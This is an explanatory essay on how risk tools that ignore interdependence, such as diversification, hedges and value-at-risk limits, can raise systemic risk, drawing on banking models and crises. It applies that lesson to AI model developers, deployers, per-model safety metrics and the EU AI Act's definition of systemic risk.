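# How risk management and safety metrics that ignore interdependence can raise systemic risk from AI

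## Risk tools, systemic risk and safety metrics

Systemic risk is the risk that many parts of a system fail together or bring each other down, so that the system stops working. Economists developed the idea for banks. When one bank fails because it made bad loans, the damage may stop with its owners and lenders. But a whole banking system can fail even when most of its banks managed their own affairs carefully, harming people who never dealt with any of them. Research on such crises has found that making each institution safer on its own can raise the chance that many fail at once.

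This may also happen with artificial intelligence. Companies in many industries now depend on a small number of AI models, and each company manages its own risk from depending on them. The developers of those models mostly measure safety one model at a time.

### What risk tools do for one institution

Diversification means spreading money over many separate bets. If a lender lends $100 to one borrower who has a 2% chance of not paying it back, the lender has a 2% chance of losing everything. If the lender instead lends $1 to each of a hundred such borrowers, the average loss is still about $2, but the chance of losing everything is practically nil, provided the borrowers do not all get into trouble for the same reason.

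Insurance swaps a large uncertain loss for a small certain one. A warehouse owner pays a premium every year, and the insurer pays if the building burns. A derivative is a contract whose payout depends on the price of something else, or on an event such as a company's default. An airline can buy a derivative that covers part of its extra fuel bill when prices rise. Under both contracts the loss still happens, but another party has agreed to bear it, so the buyer is protected only as far as that party can pay.

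A hedge is a step that an institution takes to reduce its own exposure to a loss. Hedges include diversification, insurance and derivatives, as well as simpler arrangements such as keeping a backup supplier.

Banks use value-at-risk to summarize how much they stand to lose. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give the example of a portfolio with a one-day 95% value-at-risk of $1 million, which has a 95% chance of losing no more than $1 million in a day. The measurement alone doesn't protect banks, so managers typically set a limit on the figure and cut their positions when the portfolio exceeds it. Touzet and colleagues point out that the figure doesn't show how much the portfolio could lose on the worst 5% of days. Risk managers therefore also compute expected shortfall, the average loss on those days.

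A value-at-risk figure describes one portfolio. Suppose two banks each report a one-day 95% value-at-risk of $1 million, meaning that each expects to lose more than that on 5% of days. Both will exceed $1 million in losses on the same day about once in 400 days (5% of 5%) if their losses are independent, but about once in 20 days if they hold the same assets. A supervisor who has only the two reports cannot tell which is the case.

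### Systemic risk and its three channels

In *The Concept of Systemic Risk* (2009), the European Central Bank wrote that economists had no commonly accepted definition of the term. It distinguished three forms of systemic risk, which can occur separately or together: a shock that hits many institutions at once, contagion from one institution to the next, and the unravelling of imbalances that have built up over time.

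When a shock hits several institutions at once, the cause is usually a common exposure, meaning a dependence that they share. A wave of mortgage defaults is one example, given in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the EU body that monitors the financial system as a whole. The report compares the situation to an ecosystem without diversity, which a single change in climate can destroy. An institution may not know that it has the exposure. A bank that has no dealings with a fragile firm can still depend on it, because the bank's trading partners do.

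The shock need not be financial either. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike brought down millions of Windows computers around the world, and somebody had to repair each one by hand. Cecchetti and colleagues list the case separately, as a critical service with few suppliers, but it was also a common exposure for the customers, who had installed the software to protect themselves.

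In financial contagion, one bank fails and a second bank that had seemed solvent fails after it, perhaps because the first owed it money. The ECB describes how lending between banks makes this possible. Banks need cash at different times, so they do better by lending to each other than by each holding a large reserve. But if so many need cash at once that the system's total reserves cannot cover what the banks have promised one another, failures can spread through these loans.

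Imbalances take longer to develop. In a lending boom, rising asset prices make borrowers look safer, so banks lend more, which pushes prices up further, and everyone grows less careful. A small event then ends the boom, and many institutions take losses at the same time. The channels also reinforce one another. For example, a recession that weakens every bank makes each less able to survive another bank's collapse.

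Any of the three can lead to joint failure, which means several institutions failing at the same time. With AI models, it also means several models going wrong on the same input. The remedies differ, though. Cutting the loans between banks would limit contagion but would not protect banks that all hold the same mortgages.

Institutions have little incentive to deal with this on their own. When a bank fails, its owners lose at most what they invested, while other banks, the public and often the state bear the rest. Economists use the term externality for a cost that falls on others and that the decision-maker does not take into account. Cecchetti and colleagues trace systemic risk in finance to such externalities, which lead banks to take more risk than is good for society.

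That is the case for having two kinds of oversight. Microprudential oversight checks each institution's own soundness, such as whether a bank has enough capital to absorb potential losses. Macroprudential oversight checks the system that the institutions form together, including whether too many banks have the same exposure, whether overall borrowing has grown too fast, and whether shared infrastructure such as payment systems would keep working under stress. The two can give opposite advice. A supervisor watching one struggling bank may want it to sell its risky assets, while a supervisor responsible for the system has to consider whether there would be enough buyers if forty banks sold in the same week.

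### Developers, deployers and local safety metrics

A developer trains an AI model, and a deployer puts it to use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are developers, while a bank that uses one of their models to sort customer complaints is a deployer. A company can be both, for example when a developer uses its own model to write software.

EU law makes a similar distinction in slightly different terms. Under *Article 3* in the European Commission's text of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, a "provider" develops an AI model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. So a software firm that sells a product built on another company's model is the provider of that product, even though it didn't train the model.

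Cecchetti and colleagues note that thousands of companies use AI models that trace back to very few providers, because such models are so expensive to build and maintain. They add that a flaw in a widely used model could make many institutions fail at the same time, and that traditional bank stress tests, which track who owes money to whom, capture this danger poorly.

Developers and outside testers score models for safety before and after release. A local safety metric is a score for one model or company, calculated without regard to the others. The simplest is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. If a model refuses 970 of 1,000 requests for help with crimes, its refusal rate on that test is 97%.

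Plain requests are an easy test because people who want to misuse a model learn to disguise their requests. Testers therefore also measure the attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts to get around a model's safeguards that succeed. This rate depends heavily on how skilled and persistent the testers are. Even a low rate can leave a model vulnerable to repeated attempts. If each attempt independently has a 3% chance of working, someone who makes a hundred attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

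A dangerous-capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer decides, in advance, that a model would be too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. One example is knowing enough practical biology to guide a novice through making a pathogen. The developer tests for that ability and, if the model has it, adds safeguards or holds the model back. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary rulebook for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, includes a version of this. Each developer that signs it writes its own "systemic risk tiers" and uses them to decide whether the risks from its models are acceptable. If they are not, the developer has to add mitigations and reassess the model until every risk it has identified is acceptable, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

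Touzet and colleagues warn against treating a capability score as a measure of risk. They argue that a capability is a source of risk, and that how much harm follows depends on who uses it, against what target and by what route. They describe the score as an input to a risk calculation that developers too often present as the result. This objection would apply even if there were only one AI model. When several are in use, a score for one model also does not show whether the others fail when it does.

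### "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. There it means a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market and could spread at scale to companies and products further down the chain. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended several parts of the Act in July 2026 but left this definition unchanged, as can be seen in the updated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*.

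The EU AI Act applies the term "systemic risk" to individual models. Under *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model that it judges equivalent in capabilities or impact. The Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Any of these could cause enormous damage through a single model. A frontier model that made it much easier to build a biological weapon would pose a systemic risk under the Act, but ten older models that rejected the same loan applicants at ten banks for the same bad reason probably would not.

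The Act takes some account of interdependence. According to the European Commission's text of *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage that precedes the Act's articles, systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. The recital's examples include an event that sets off a chain reaction across a whole city or field of activity. But whether a developer has extra duties depends mainly on what a single model can do.

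Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that defining systemic risk by the advanced capabilities of single models is a conceptual mistake. They say it contradicts decades of research in finance, which focuses on how the parts of a system interact. Their own scheme has four levels. In the first, one widely adopted model can fail and cause hundreds of applications to fail too. In the second, several models can fail together because their developers used similar data or designs. Both are common exposures in the financial sense. The other two levels concern models inside large online platforms, where feedback loops can spread harm, and models inside institutions such as courts, police forces and banks.

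Much of their criticism concerns the word "specific". Hacker and colleagues conclude that the law supports a fairly narrow reading, on which the level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in the rest. An even narrower reading, on which a type of risk must exist only in the most advanced models, would cover almost nothing, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. They would prefer a broader reading that requires only that the most advanced models have the capability in question. Ordinary text generation would then count, so the definition could cover large-scale discrimination or false information. The reading they think the law supports excludes any risk that is about equal in old and new models, however large it is. It therefore tends to exclude weaknesses that all models share, which are an obvious way for models to fail together.

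They also point out that a frontier model can lose its status when a better one comes out, even though the same companies go on using it for the same purposes. They object to the requirement of an impact on the EU market, which doesn't fit harms such as discrimination well, and they object that the Code leaves fundamental rights off its list of four risks.

One can defend the Act on practical grounds, because regulators need a clear line and counting training operations is much easier than mapping who depends on whom. Hacker and colleagues accept this. They do not object to limiting the heaviest duties to certain models by computing power, capability or company size, so as to spare small firms or concentrate enforcement. They object that the Act presents this choice about whom to regulate as a definition of the risk itself, and on that point they seem to be right. In practice, a developer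 can find its model's "systemic risk" acceptable under the Code without having learned much about whether the model would fail at the same time as its competitors' models.

The finding about hedging concerns systemic risk in the economists' sense, and it leaves two questions about AI open. Can deployers who each reduce their own exposure, and developers who each improve a local safety metric, together make joint failure more likely? If so, what evaluation would detect the problem while every company's own figures were improving?

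## Why diversification can make joint failure more likely

In *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, Wagner (2010) used a model of two banks to prove that diversification lowers each bank's own chance of failing but makes a crisis in which both fail more likely. If such a crisis costs more than two separate failures would, Wagner concluded, full diversification is not best for society.

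The model leaves out most of what banks do. *Diversification Can Control Probability of Default or Risk, but Not Both* (2021), a later article on the same model, describes two banks that each collect one unit of money from investors. A share d of that money is deposits, which the bank must be able to pay back. Bank 1 buys asset X and bank 2 buys asset Y. The assets' values are independent, and each is equally likely to end up anywhere between zero and some maximum. A bank fails if its assets end up worth less than d. The banks can diversify by swapping some of their assets.

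### Two banks and two assets

Let the maximum be 1 and let d be 0.1. If each bank holds one asset, each fails with probability d, or 10%. Both fail with probability d squared, or 1%, and exactly one fails 18% of the time.

Now suppose each bank holds half of both assets. Each portfolio is worth the average of X and Y, so a bank fails when X and Y add up to less than 0.2. If we plot X against Y on a square with sides of length 1, those outcomes fill a triangle in the corner with two sides of length 0.2. Its area is ½ × 0.2², or 2%, so each bank's chance of failing drops from 10% to 2%. But the banks now hold the same portfolio and always fail together, so the chance of joint failure doubles from 1% to 2%.

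Individual outcomes show where the extra joint failures come from. If X ends up at 0.02, bank 1 would fail without sharing. If Y is then worth 0.5, sharing leaves each bank with 0.26 and saves bank 1. This is the usual case, and it is why diversification is well regarded. If Y is worth only 0.15, sharing leaves each bank with 0.085 and both fail, although bank 2 would have survived alone. If Y is worth 0.05, both banks fail with or without sharing.

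Sharing can add joint failures but never remove one, because any mix of two values below 0.1 is also below 0.1. This argument doesn't require the values to be uniformly distributed or the banks to share everything, and the 2021 article confirms that the result also holds for normally distributed returns.

This result requires the banks to hold positive amounts of both assets. The 2021 article also covers short positions, which pay off when an asset falls in value. Suppose each bank shorts the other's asset by an amount equal to 20% of its funds and puts the proceeds into its own asset. The chance of joint failure then drops from 1% to about 0.8%, while each bank's own chance of failing rises from 10% to about 17%. This looks more like the same trade-off in reverse, although the article presents it as a different picture of diversification. The short positions make the two portfolios less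 alike, but they also make each bank less safe.

Wagner extends the analysis to insurance between banks and to financial integration. If two banks promise to cover half of each other's losses, for instance, they are in much the same position as if they had swapped half their assets.

### When sharing is worse for society

Sharing can still be worthwhile even though it doubles joint failures, because it eliminates the 18% of cases in which exactly one bank fails and lowers the expected number of bank failures from 0.2 to 0.04.

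If one bank failing alone costs society 1 and both failing costs C, the expected cost is 0.18 + 0.01C with separate assets and 0.02C with shared assets. Sharing is therefore worse only if C is more than 18.

That condition is demanding. Two separate failures do 2 units of damage, so a joint failure must do more than nine times as much damage as the same two failures on different occasions. One reason to expect some extra damage is that there may be too few healthy banks left to buy the failed banks' assets. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) write in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* that economic disruption tends to grow disproportionately as more banks fail at once. But a C of 3 would also be disproportionate, and at that value society should still want the banks to share.

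As banks get safer, C also has to be higher for sharing everything to be worse than sharing nothing. For any d up to one half, it has to exceed 2(1 − d)/d. If each bank has a 1% chance of failing on its own asset, instead of 10%, a joint failure has to cost more than 198 times as much as a single one. This is because joint failures of independent banks become very rare, so doubling them adds little, while the single failures that sharing prevents are still fairly common.

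### Why no bank chooses the safer arrangement

Suppose C is 30, so that society would be better off if the banks kept to separate assets. Each bank can cut its own chance of failing from 10% to 2% by splitting its holdings equally between the two assets, whatever the other bank does. If only bank 1 diversifies, the chance of joint failure rises from 1% to 1.5%. If bank 2 does too, it rises to 2%. This increase is an externality that neither bank has a reason to prevent.

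Both banks prefer this outcome, and the public bears the harm. Voluntary coordination between them would therefore not help, since neither would want to agree to stay separate.

Diversification could become a trap if banks suffered more from failing together than from failing alone. Tasca and colleagues (2017), in the *Journal of Economic Dynamics and Control*, describe earlier models of this kind, in which one bank's diversification makes the other more likely to have to sell assets at a loss. In the two-bank example, both banks would prefer separate assets if failing together hurt each of them more than 9 times as much as failing alone. But a bank that went back to a single asset by itself would gain only if the multiple were above 17, because part of the benefit of holding different assets goes to the other bank. Between 9 and 17, each bank would still diversify, even though both would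 be better off with separate assets.

Supervisors' usual tools would not correct this. A bank that holds one asset has a 5% chance that its portfolio will be worth less than 0.05, which is half of what it owes depositors. If the bank splits its portfolio equally between the two assets, that 5% threshold rises to about 0.16, well above what it owes. Both banks can therefore report a large improvement in their 95% value-at-risk even though the chance that both fail has doubled.

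### Sharing less, or sharing differently

The figure of 18 compares sharing everything with sharing nothing, but banks can also swap a small part of their assets. Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020), in *How dark is the dark side of diversification?*, give formulas for any degree of sharing in Wagner's model. With d at 0.1 they yield these probabilities:

| Share of its assets each bank swaps | A given bank fails | Exactly one bank fails | Both banks fail |
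|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 18% | 1% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 3.1% | 3.75% | 1.25% |
| 50% | 2% | 0% | 2% |

A small swap gives a bank most of the benefit with much less of the harm. Swapping 20% provides about six-sevenths of the safety the bank would get from swapping half, with a quarter of the increase in joint failures. At a C of 18, where full sharing and no sharing cost society the same, swapping 20% costs about 27% less than either.

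The same formulas give the best fraction of assets to swap as 1/(1 + √(C − 1)), as long as C is no more than 82. When a joint failure costs as much as two single ones, C is 2 and the banks should swap half their assets. They should swap a third when C is 5, a fifth when C is 17, and nothing when C is above 82. This supports Wagner's conclusion that any extra cost of a joint failure makes full diversification too much, and that the best degree of it "may be arbitrarily low". In this example, a regulator would do better to limit how much the banks' holdings overlap than to ban sharing for any C between 2 and 82.

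With more assets to choose from, banks can diversify without holding the same assets. Suppose there are four independent assets of the same kind, and bank 1 splits its portfolio equally between the first two while bank 2 splits its portfolio equally between the other two. Each bank still fails 2% of the time, as it did when they shared two assets, but both fail together only 0.04% of the time, one-fiftieth as often as before.

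Beale and colleagues studied model systems in which many banks spread their money over several assets, and in which several banks failing at once cost more than the same banks failing separately. Two measures, one of the banks' exposure to risk and one of their diversity, largely explained the expected cost. They suggest that regulators encourage "a more diverse diversification", which they think could also reduce the need for banks to hold extra capital.

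A bank has no more reason to cooperate here than before. Bank 1 could buy into all four assets and cut its own chance of failing from 2% to about 0.1%. If bank 2 did the same, both would fail about 0.1% of the time, more than twice as often as with separate pairs. Again, that would be bad for society only if the cost C were above about 59. Calculating the diversity figure that Beale and colleagues use requires all the banks' individual exposures, which normally only a regulator has.

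Diversifying doesn't always make investors' portfolios more similar. *Systemic risk from investment similarities*, a study of the holdings of US mutual funds, found that during the global financial crisis the average portfolio became more diversified and less similar to the others. The finding may not apply to banks, and an average can hide groups of funds with nearly identical holdings. Still, it is evidence against using diversification as a proxy for similarity, so supervisors have to measure the overlap between portfolios directly.

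### Fat tails

The cost threshold is high largely because the example assumes that asset values are uniformly distributed. A shared portfolio then fails only if both assets do badly, since X and Y cannot add up to less than 0.2 unless each is below 0.2. Many real losses have fatter tails, meaning extreme losses are more likely. Bouchaud explains in *Fat Tails and Diversification* that a very large total loss requires many things to go wrong together when tails are thin, but only a single catastrophe when they are fat. Such a catastrophe in a shared asset can bring down everyone who holds it.

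If each bank still has a 10% chance of failing on a single asset, but the assets' returns follow a normal distribution, sharing half leaves each bank with a 3.5% chance of failing, and the two always fail together. C then has to exceed only about 7 for sharing to be worse.

The Cauchy distribution has such fat tails that it has no mean, and the average of two independent Cauchy variables has the same distribution as one of them. With Cauchy returns, sharing therefore doesn't make the individual bank safer. Each bank still fails 10% of the time, while the chance of joint failure rises from 1% to 10%. Sharing is then worse for society if a joint failure does more harm than two single failures.

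Banks lose their reason to diversify when tails are heavier still. Ibragimov (2009), in *Portfolio diversification and value at risk under thick-tailedness*, shows that diversification reduces value at risk when tails are moderately heavy but increases it when they are extremely heavy. Real losses are limited, and Ibragimov and Walden, in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*, find similar results for many risks with a maximum loss, provided the possible losses are spread over a wide enough range.

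So the conflict between private and public interest is probably sharpest for risks in between, where sharing still makes each bank a little safer but adds many joint failures. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2011) model this conflict for financial intermediaries in *Diversification disasters*. In their model, the level of diversification that is best for each firm can be too high for society, and the size of the problem depends critically on the probability distribution of the risks. The best outcome for society has less risk-sharing and a lower probability of massive collapses. According to the 2021 article, their result concerns full diversification, whereas Wagner's covers any degree of it.

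Firms can also share too little risk. In *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden consider insurers with limited liability that face heavy-tailed losses. These insurers may refuse to cover catastrophes or to pool them through reinsurance, even when the market as a whole has enough capital to spread the risk fully. The paper suggests a possible role for a central agency in getting insurers to share risk. A regulator who relied only on Wagner's work might discourage that sharing and make the market worse.

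### The dispute over value-at-risk

Cadenas and colleagues raise a different objection. They accept Wagner's calculation and extend it, but argue that banks and regulators in practice judge risk by value-at-risk, not by the probability of joint failure. Regulators accepted value-at-risk in the mid-1990s as a basis for deciding how much capital a bank must hold. By that measure, Cadenas and colleagues say, diversification reduces the risk of each bank and of the system, and has no "dark side". A regulator who worries about joint failure would therefore require more capital from diversified banks, while one who relies on value-at-risk would require less.

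Their point about individual banks is right for most degrees of sharing in the model. It also applies to expected shortfall, so a regulator could not avoid the problem by switching to that measure. Their point about the system is weaker, because they measure systemic risk by how much the two banks' portfolios could lose in total. As long as both banks swap the same share, the total is always X + Y, so the chance that it falls below the 0.2 the banks owe between them is 2% with or without sharing. A supervisor watching only the total could not distinguish a system in which one bank fails 18% of the time from one in which the banks only fail together.

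## How hedges and risk limits fed market crises

In Wagner's two-bank model, the banks' actions don't affect the value of their assets. In real markets, many hedges and risk limits force their users to sell when prices fall, which can push prices down further. A hedge can also pass a risk to another firm that fails when the buyer needs the protection. Both effects have contributed to financial crises, although hedging is harmless in many markets and can make some safer.

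### Risk limits that force sales

Suppose a fund has assets of 100 and debts of 90, so its equity, the part that belongs to its owners, is 10. A rule limits its assets to 10 times its equity. If prices fall by 1%, its assets are worth 99, and since it still owes 90, its equity drops to 9. The fund may now hold only 90 of assets, so the loss of 1 forces it to sell 9 and use the money to repay debt.

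If one small fund does this, other investors will buy the 9 at about the going price. But if many funds have the same limit, they all sell at once. If their sales push the price down by another 0.5%, each fund then has to sell about half as much as it did the first time, which pushes the price down by about another 0.25%, and so on. When the selling ends, the price has fallen by about 2%, twice the original drop. If the first round of sales had lowered the price by 1%, the next round would have been about as large, and the selling would have stopped only when other investors found the price low enough to buy.

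A value-at-risk limit makes forced sales larger when prices fall. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) models financial institutions whose value-at-risk may not exceed their capital. If value-at-risk is 10% of assets, an institution can hold assets worth up to 10 times its capital. But standard methods estimate value-at-risk from recent price movements, so a fall in prices can raise the estimate as well as reduce capital. If the estimate rises to 12.5%, a fund with assets of 99 and capital of 9 can hold only 72 and has to sell 27. At 10%, it would have had to sell 9.

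The institutions in the model care only about expected profit. They trade with value investors, who buy more as the price falls. In the example Danielsson and colleagues use, outside news alone would cause volatility of 40% a year. When the institutions have plenty of capital, they also buy as the price falls, which keeps volatility below that level. As losses use up their capital, they start selling as the price falls, and volatility climbs well above 40%. In one simulation, Danielsson and colleagues fed the same news into a market with these institutions and a market without them. Prices rose much higher in the market with the institutions, and then crashed much further.

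An institution that is short of capital also sells its other assets, so two assets with unrelated underlying values can fall together. The independence assumed in the two-bank example may therefore disappear in a crisis. Danielsson and colleagues note that such jumps in correlation have repeatedly surprised bank trading desks that relied on historical patterns.

They recommend that institutions build up extra capital in good times and use it in bad times. A buffer doesn't help if nobody is allowed to use it. They illustrate this with a story from the economist Charles Goodhart, in which a traveller arrives at a station late at night and finds one taxi, but the driver refuses to take the traveller because local rules require a taxi to be at the stand at all times.

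Institutions would not necessarily do better without limits. In Zigrand and Danielsson's *Equilibrium Asset Pricing with Systemic Risk*, unregulated investors borrow too much, and rules based on value-at-risk can lower systemic risk, but these rules also worsen risk-sharing and make the market more volatile and less liquid. *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle* finds that a value-at-risk rule generally amplifies economic shocks but can sometimes soften the effect of loan defaults on banks.

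### Portfolio insurance in 1987

In the 1980s many large American investors used portfolio insurance to try to cap their losses on shares. Instead of buying put options, which give the holder the right to sell at a fixed price, they imitated them with a trading rule. The rule was to sell shares, or futures contracts on a share index, as prices fell and buy them back as prices rose. This limits an investor's losses as long as somebody will buy at close to the current price.

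On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%. The presidential task force that investigated the crash found that portfolio insurers sold almost $2 billion of shares that day, as well as futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares. Their futures sales made up more than 40% of trading in the futures market, excluding trades by the exchange's own floor traders.

Danielsson and colleagues write that the widely accepted account of the crash centres on this feedback. The feedback was probably not the only cause, since share prices also fell steeply that month in countries where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance. Buying real put options might not have prevented the problem, because the firms that sell options often hedge by following much the same rule.

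### British pension funds in 2022

Many British pension funds have promised to pay fixed pensions for decades. When long-term interest rates fall, a fund needs more money today to cover a pension it will pay in 30 years. Funds hedged this risk with "liability-driven investment". They held long-term UK government bonds, known as gilts, which gain value when interest rates fall. Many borrowed to buy more gilts than they could otherwise afford and pledged the gilts as security for the loans.

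When interest rates rose, the gilts and the pension promises both lost value, so the hedge worked as intended. But the fall in the value of the promises brought in no cash, while the lenders wanted more security at once. Suppose a fund has put in £100 million of its own money, borrowed £200 million and bought £300 million of gilts. If the gilts lose a quarter of their value, they are worth £225 million, and only £25 million of that is the fund's own money. The gilts are now worth nine times the fund's own money, up from three. To get back to three, the fund has to sell £150 million of gilts, or two-thirds of what it has left.

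On 23 September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, and the prices of its bonds, called gilts, fell sharply. Pension funds and their managers sold gilts to raise cash, and prices fell further. The Bank of England began buying gilts on 28 September and had bought £19.3 billion by 14 October. It later told Parliament that the funds might otherwise have had to sell at least £50 billion of long-term gilts in a short time, in a market that normally traded about £12 billion a day.

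The Bank resold the gilts within a few months and made a profit. This suggests that forced sales had pushed prices too low, although the government had by then also dropped most of the tax cuts.

### Hedges that depend on another firm

In a credit default swap, the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller pays out if a named borrower defaults. The insurer AIG had sold so many of these swaps that it nearly went bankrupt in September 2008, and the US government rescued it. Heise and Kühn (2012) note in *Derivatives and Credit Contagion in Interconnected Networks* that if AIG had failed, its customers would have had to recognize large losses on assets they had thought were safe.

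*Entangled Financial Systems* (Zawadowski, 2009) explains why banks might not also insure against this. The banks in its model form a circle, and each specializes in a different market. Each has one risk that exactly offsets a risk of the bank on its left, and another that offsets a risk of the bank on its right, so neighbours sign contracts that cancel these risks. Hedged banks need little capital, so they hold little and borrow most of their money short-term.

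Occasionally one bank suffers a large loss that it could not insure against, and fails. Its two neighbours lent it nothing and lose no money directly. But each has lost a hedge that it cannot replace during a crisis, so it is now riskier than its capital allows. Lenders withdraw their money from both neighbours, which then fail as well, and the next banks lose a hedge in turn. A loss in one market can therefore bring down every bank in the circle.

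Any bank could protect itself by holding more capital or by insuring against its neighbours' failure, which would also help protect banks further down the chain. A single bank gains from insurance only if a crisis is likely enough, given what that bank would lose. *Densely Entangled Financial Systems* (DasGupta and Kaligounder, 2014) calculates this threshold and the one above which the banks would be better off if they all insured. With many banks, the second threshold is far lower because one failure can destroy them all. When the likelihood of a crisis lies between the two thresholds, no bank buys insurance, although every bank would be better off if they all did.

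The banks here would themselves gain from a rule that made them all insure, unlike those in the two-bank example, which liked the arrangement that was bad for the public. Zawadowski's 2009 draft proposes compulsory insurance, for example through a clearinghouse, a well-capitalized firm that stands between the two sides of every contract. The published version, Zawadowski (2013), proposes a tax on the contracts to pay for a bailout fund. DasGupta and Kaligounder find that banks insure voluntarily once each has contracts with at least half of the banks in the system, or eight partners each in a system of 16.

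However, a clearinghouse could make forced selling worse. It protects itself by demanding cash from members whenever prices move against them, and Danielsson and colleagues warn that these demands can strengthen a downward spiral.

Some evidence suggests that real banks neglect this risk. In *Counterparty Choice, Interconnectedness, and Bank Risk-taking*, Ellul and Kim (2022) used confidential regulatory data on derivatives that banks trade directly with other firms. They found that banks were more likely to choose non-bank partners that were already densely connected to others, and did not hedge those exposures. For their most important exposures, banks also tended to choose riskier partners.

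### Hedges that encourage larger bets

Even if every seller pays in full, buyers may respond to a hedge by taking more risk. Brock, Hommes and Wagener (2009), in *More hedging instruments may destabilize markets*, model traders who can buy a risky asset and hedges that each pay a fixed sum if a particular event happens. The traders agree on how risky the asset's dividends are, but they predict its price in different ways and switch to whichever method has recently done better.

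Lecture slides on the model, Wagener's *Complex evolutionary systems in behavioural finance*, show how hedges can destabilize this market. Each new hedge lowers the risk that traders see in the asset, measured as a variance. If that variance halves, a trader who expects a given profit doubles their position. An error in predicting the price then costs the trader twice as much, because the hedges cover the dividends but not prediction errors. Differences in performance between methods also grow, so traders switch methods more readily. The price can start to swing, and average welfare falls.

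In some versions of the model, adding traders who pay for perfect price predictions stabilizes prices. In others, trend-followers survive and prices may stay volatile. The model shows that this volatility is possible, but not how often it occurs.

Wagner and Nijskens (2011), in *Credit risk transfer activities and systemic risk*, looked for a similar effect in real banks. They studied 38 banks that began trading credit default swaps and 35 that issued their first collateralized loan obligation (CLO), which bundles a bank's loans and passes their risk to investors. Using share prices from 1997 to 2006, before the financial crisis, they compared each group's beta before and after the first use. Beta measures how far a share tends to move when the whole market moves by 1%.

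Beta rose by 0.21 for the CLO banks and by 0.06 for the swap banks. Wagner and Nijskens then split beta into two factors: the correlation between a bank's shares and the market, and the volatility of the shares relative to the market's. The estimates in Nijskens's doctoral thesis, *Bank risk, bailouts and ambiguity* (2012), give these values:

| | CLO banks, before | CLO banks, after | Swap banks, before | Swap banks, after |
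|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 0.84 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Correlation with the market | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Volatility relative to the market | 5.2 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Each bank looked safer judged by the volatility of its own shares, but those shares moved more closely with the rest of the market. Nijskens suggests that banks shed risks specific to their own lending and took on risks that other banks shared, much as in the two-bank example. The CLO banks' beta at first fell by about 0.19, which is consistent with the sale removing risk and the banks later adding more.

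General trends in banking don't seem to explain the result. Beta fell by 0.21 among banks of similar size in the same regions that did not issue CLOs, and hardly changed among those matched to the swap banks. The effect was strongest at large banks, but it did not appear at American swap banks, and beta fell at the most profitable and the fastest-growing swap banks. The banks also chose when to start, so they may already have been planning to take more risk. The study measured correlation with a world share index, which is only a rough guide to whether banks would fail together.

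In a more recent study, *Synthetic, but How Much Risk Transfer?*, Osberghaus and Schepens (2025) examined hedges in which euro-area banks keep their loans but pay outside investors to bear some of the losses. They found that banks chose loans for which the rules required a lot of capital relative to the actual risk. The banks then put the freed capital to other uses, which left them with less capital relative to their true risk.

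In Heise and Kühn's model, very large losses and widespread defaults became considerably more likely when banks bought swaps to cover all their loans and then used the protection to lend much more. The swaps covered the new loans only as long as the sellers stayed solvent.

### When hedging makes a system safer

Many hedges don't force anyone to sell. A farmer who agrees in spring to sell maize at a fixed price in autumn does not have to sell more when the price drops. Researchers at IAMO, a German institute for agricultural economics, found that options trading did not make prices more volatile in a European maize market. But neither theory nor data has produced a consensus on whether futures make prices more volatile, according to an article in *Choices*, an agricultural economics magazine.

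The damage from a hedge that can force sales depends on how much its users can lose before they must sell, and on whether others can afford to buy. If the pension fund in the example above had put in £200 million of its own money and borrowed only £100 million, the same fall in gilts would have left it with £125 million of its own. Its gilts would have been worth 1.8 times that, so it could have stayed below three times without selling any. In March 2023 the Bank of England's financial stability committee called for these funds to hold enough to withstand a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points.

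When a hedge passes risk to another firm, its effect on the system depends on which firm takes on the risk. *Systemic Risk Management in Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps* (Leduc, Poledna and Thurner, 2017) shows that swaps can make a banking system safer if they move risk to the right banks. If bank 1 has lent to bank 2 and buys protection from bank 3, bank 3 bears the loss if bank 2 defaults. This helps if bank 3's failure would do less damage to the rest of the system than bank 1's. The paper proposes that a regulator calculate how much each swap would add to the whole system's expected losses and charge the buyer a proportional surcharge. Swaps that reduce expected losses would carry no surcharge.

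They tested the idea by running a simulated economy of 20 banks, 100 firms and 1,300 households 10,000 times. With the surcharge, chains of bank failures were smaller and caused smaller losses than in a system with no swaps. A flat 0.2% tax on loans between banks did not make the banks less dangerous to one another, because it treated every loan alike. The worst results came from an unregulated market in which banks could also buy swaps on loans they had not made. Such swaps add risk for the seller without reducing any lender's risk, and in many runs the whole system collapsed.

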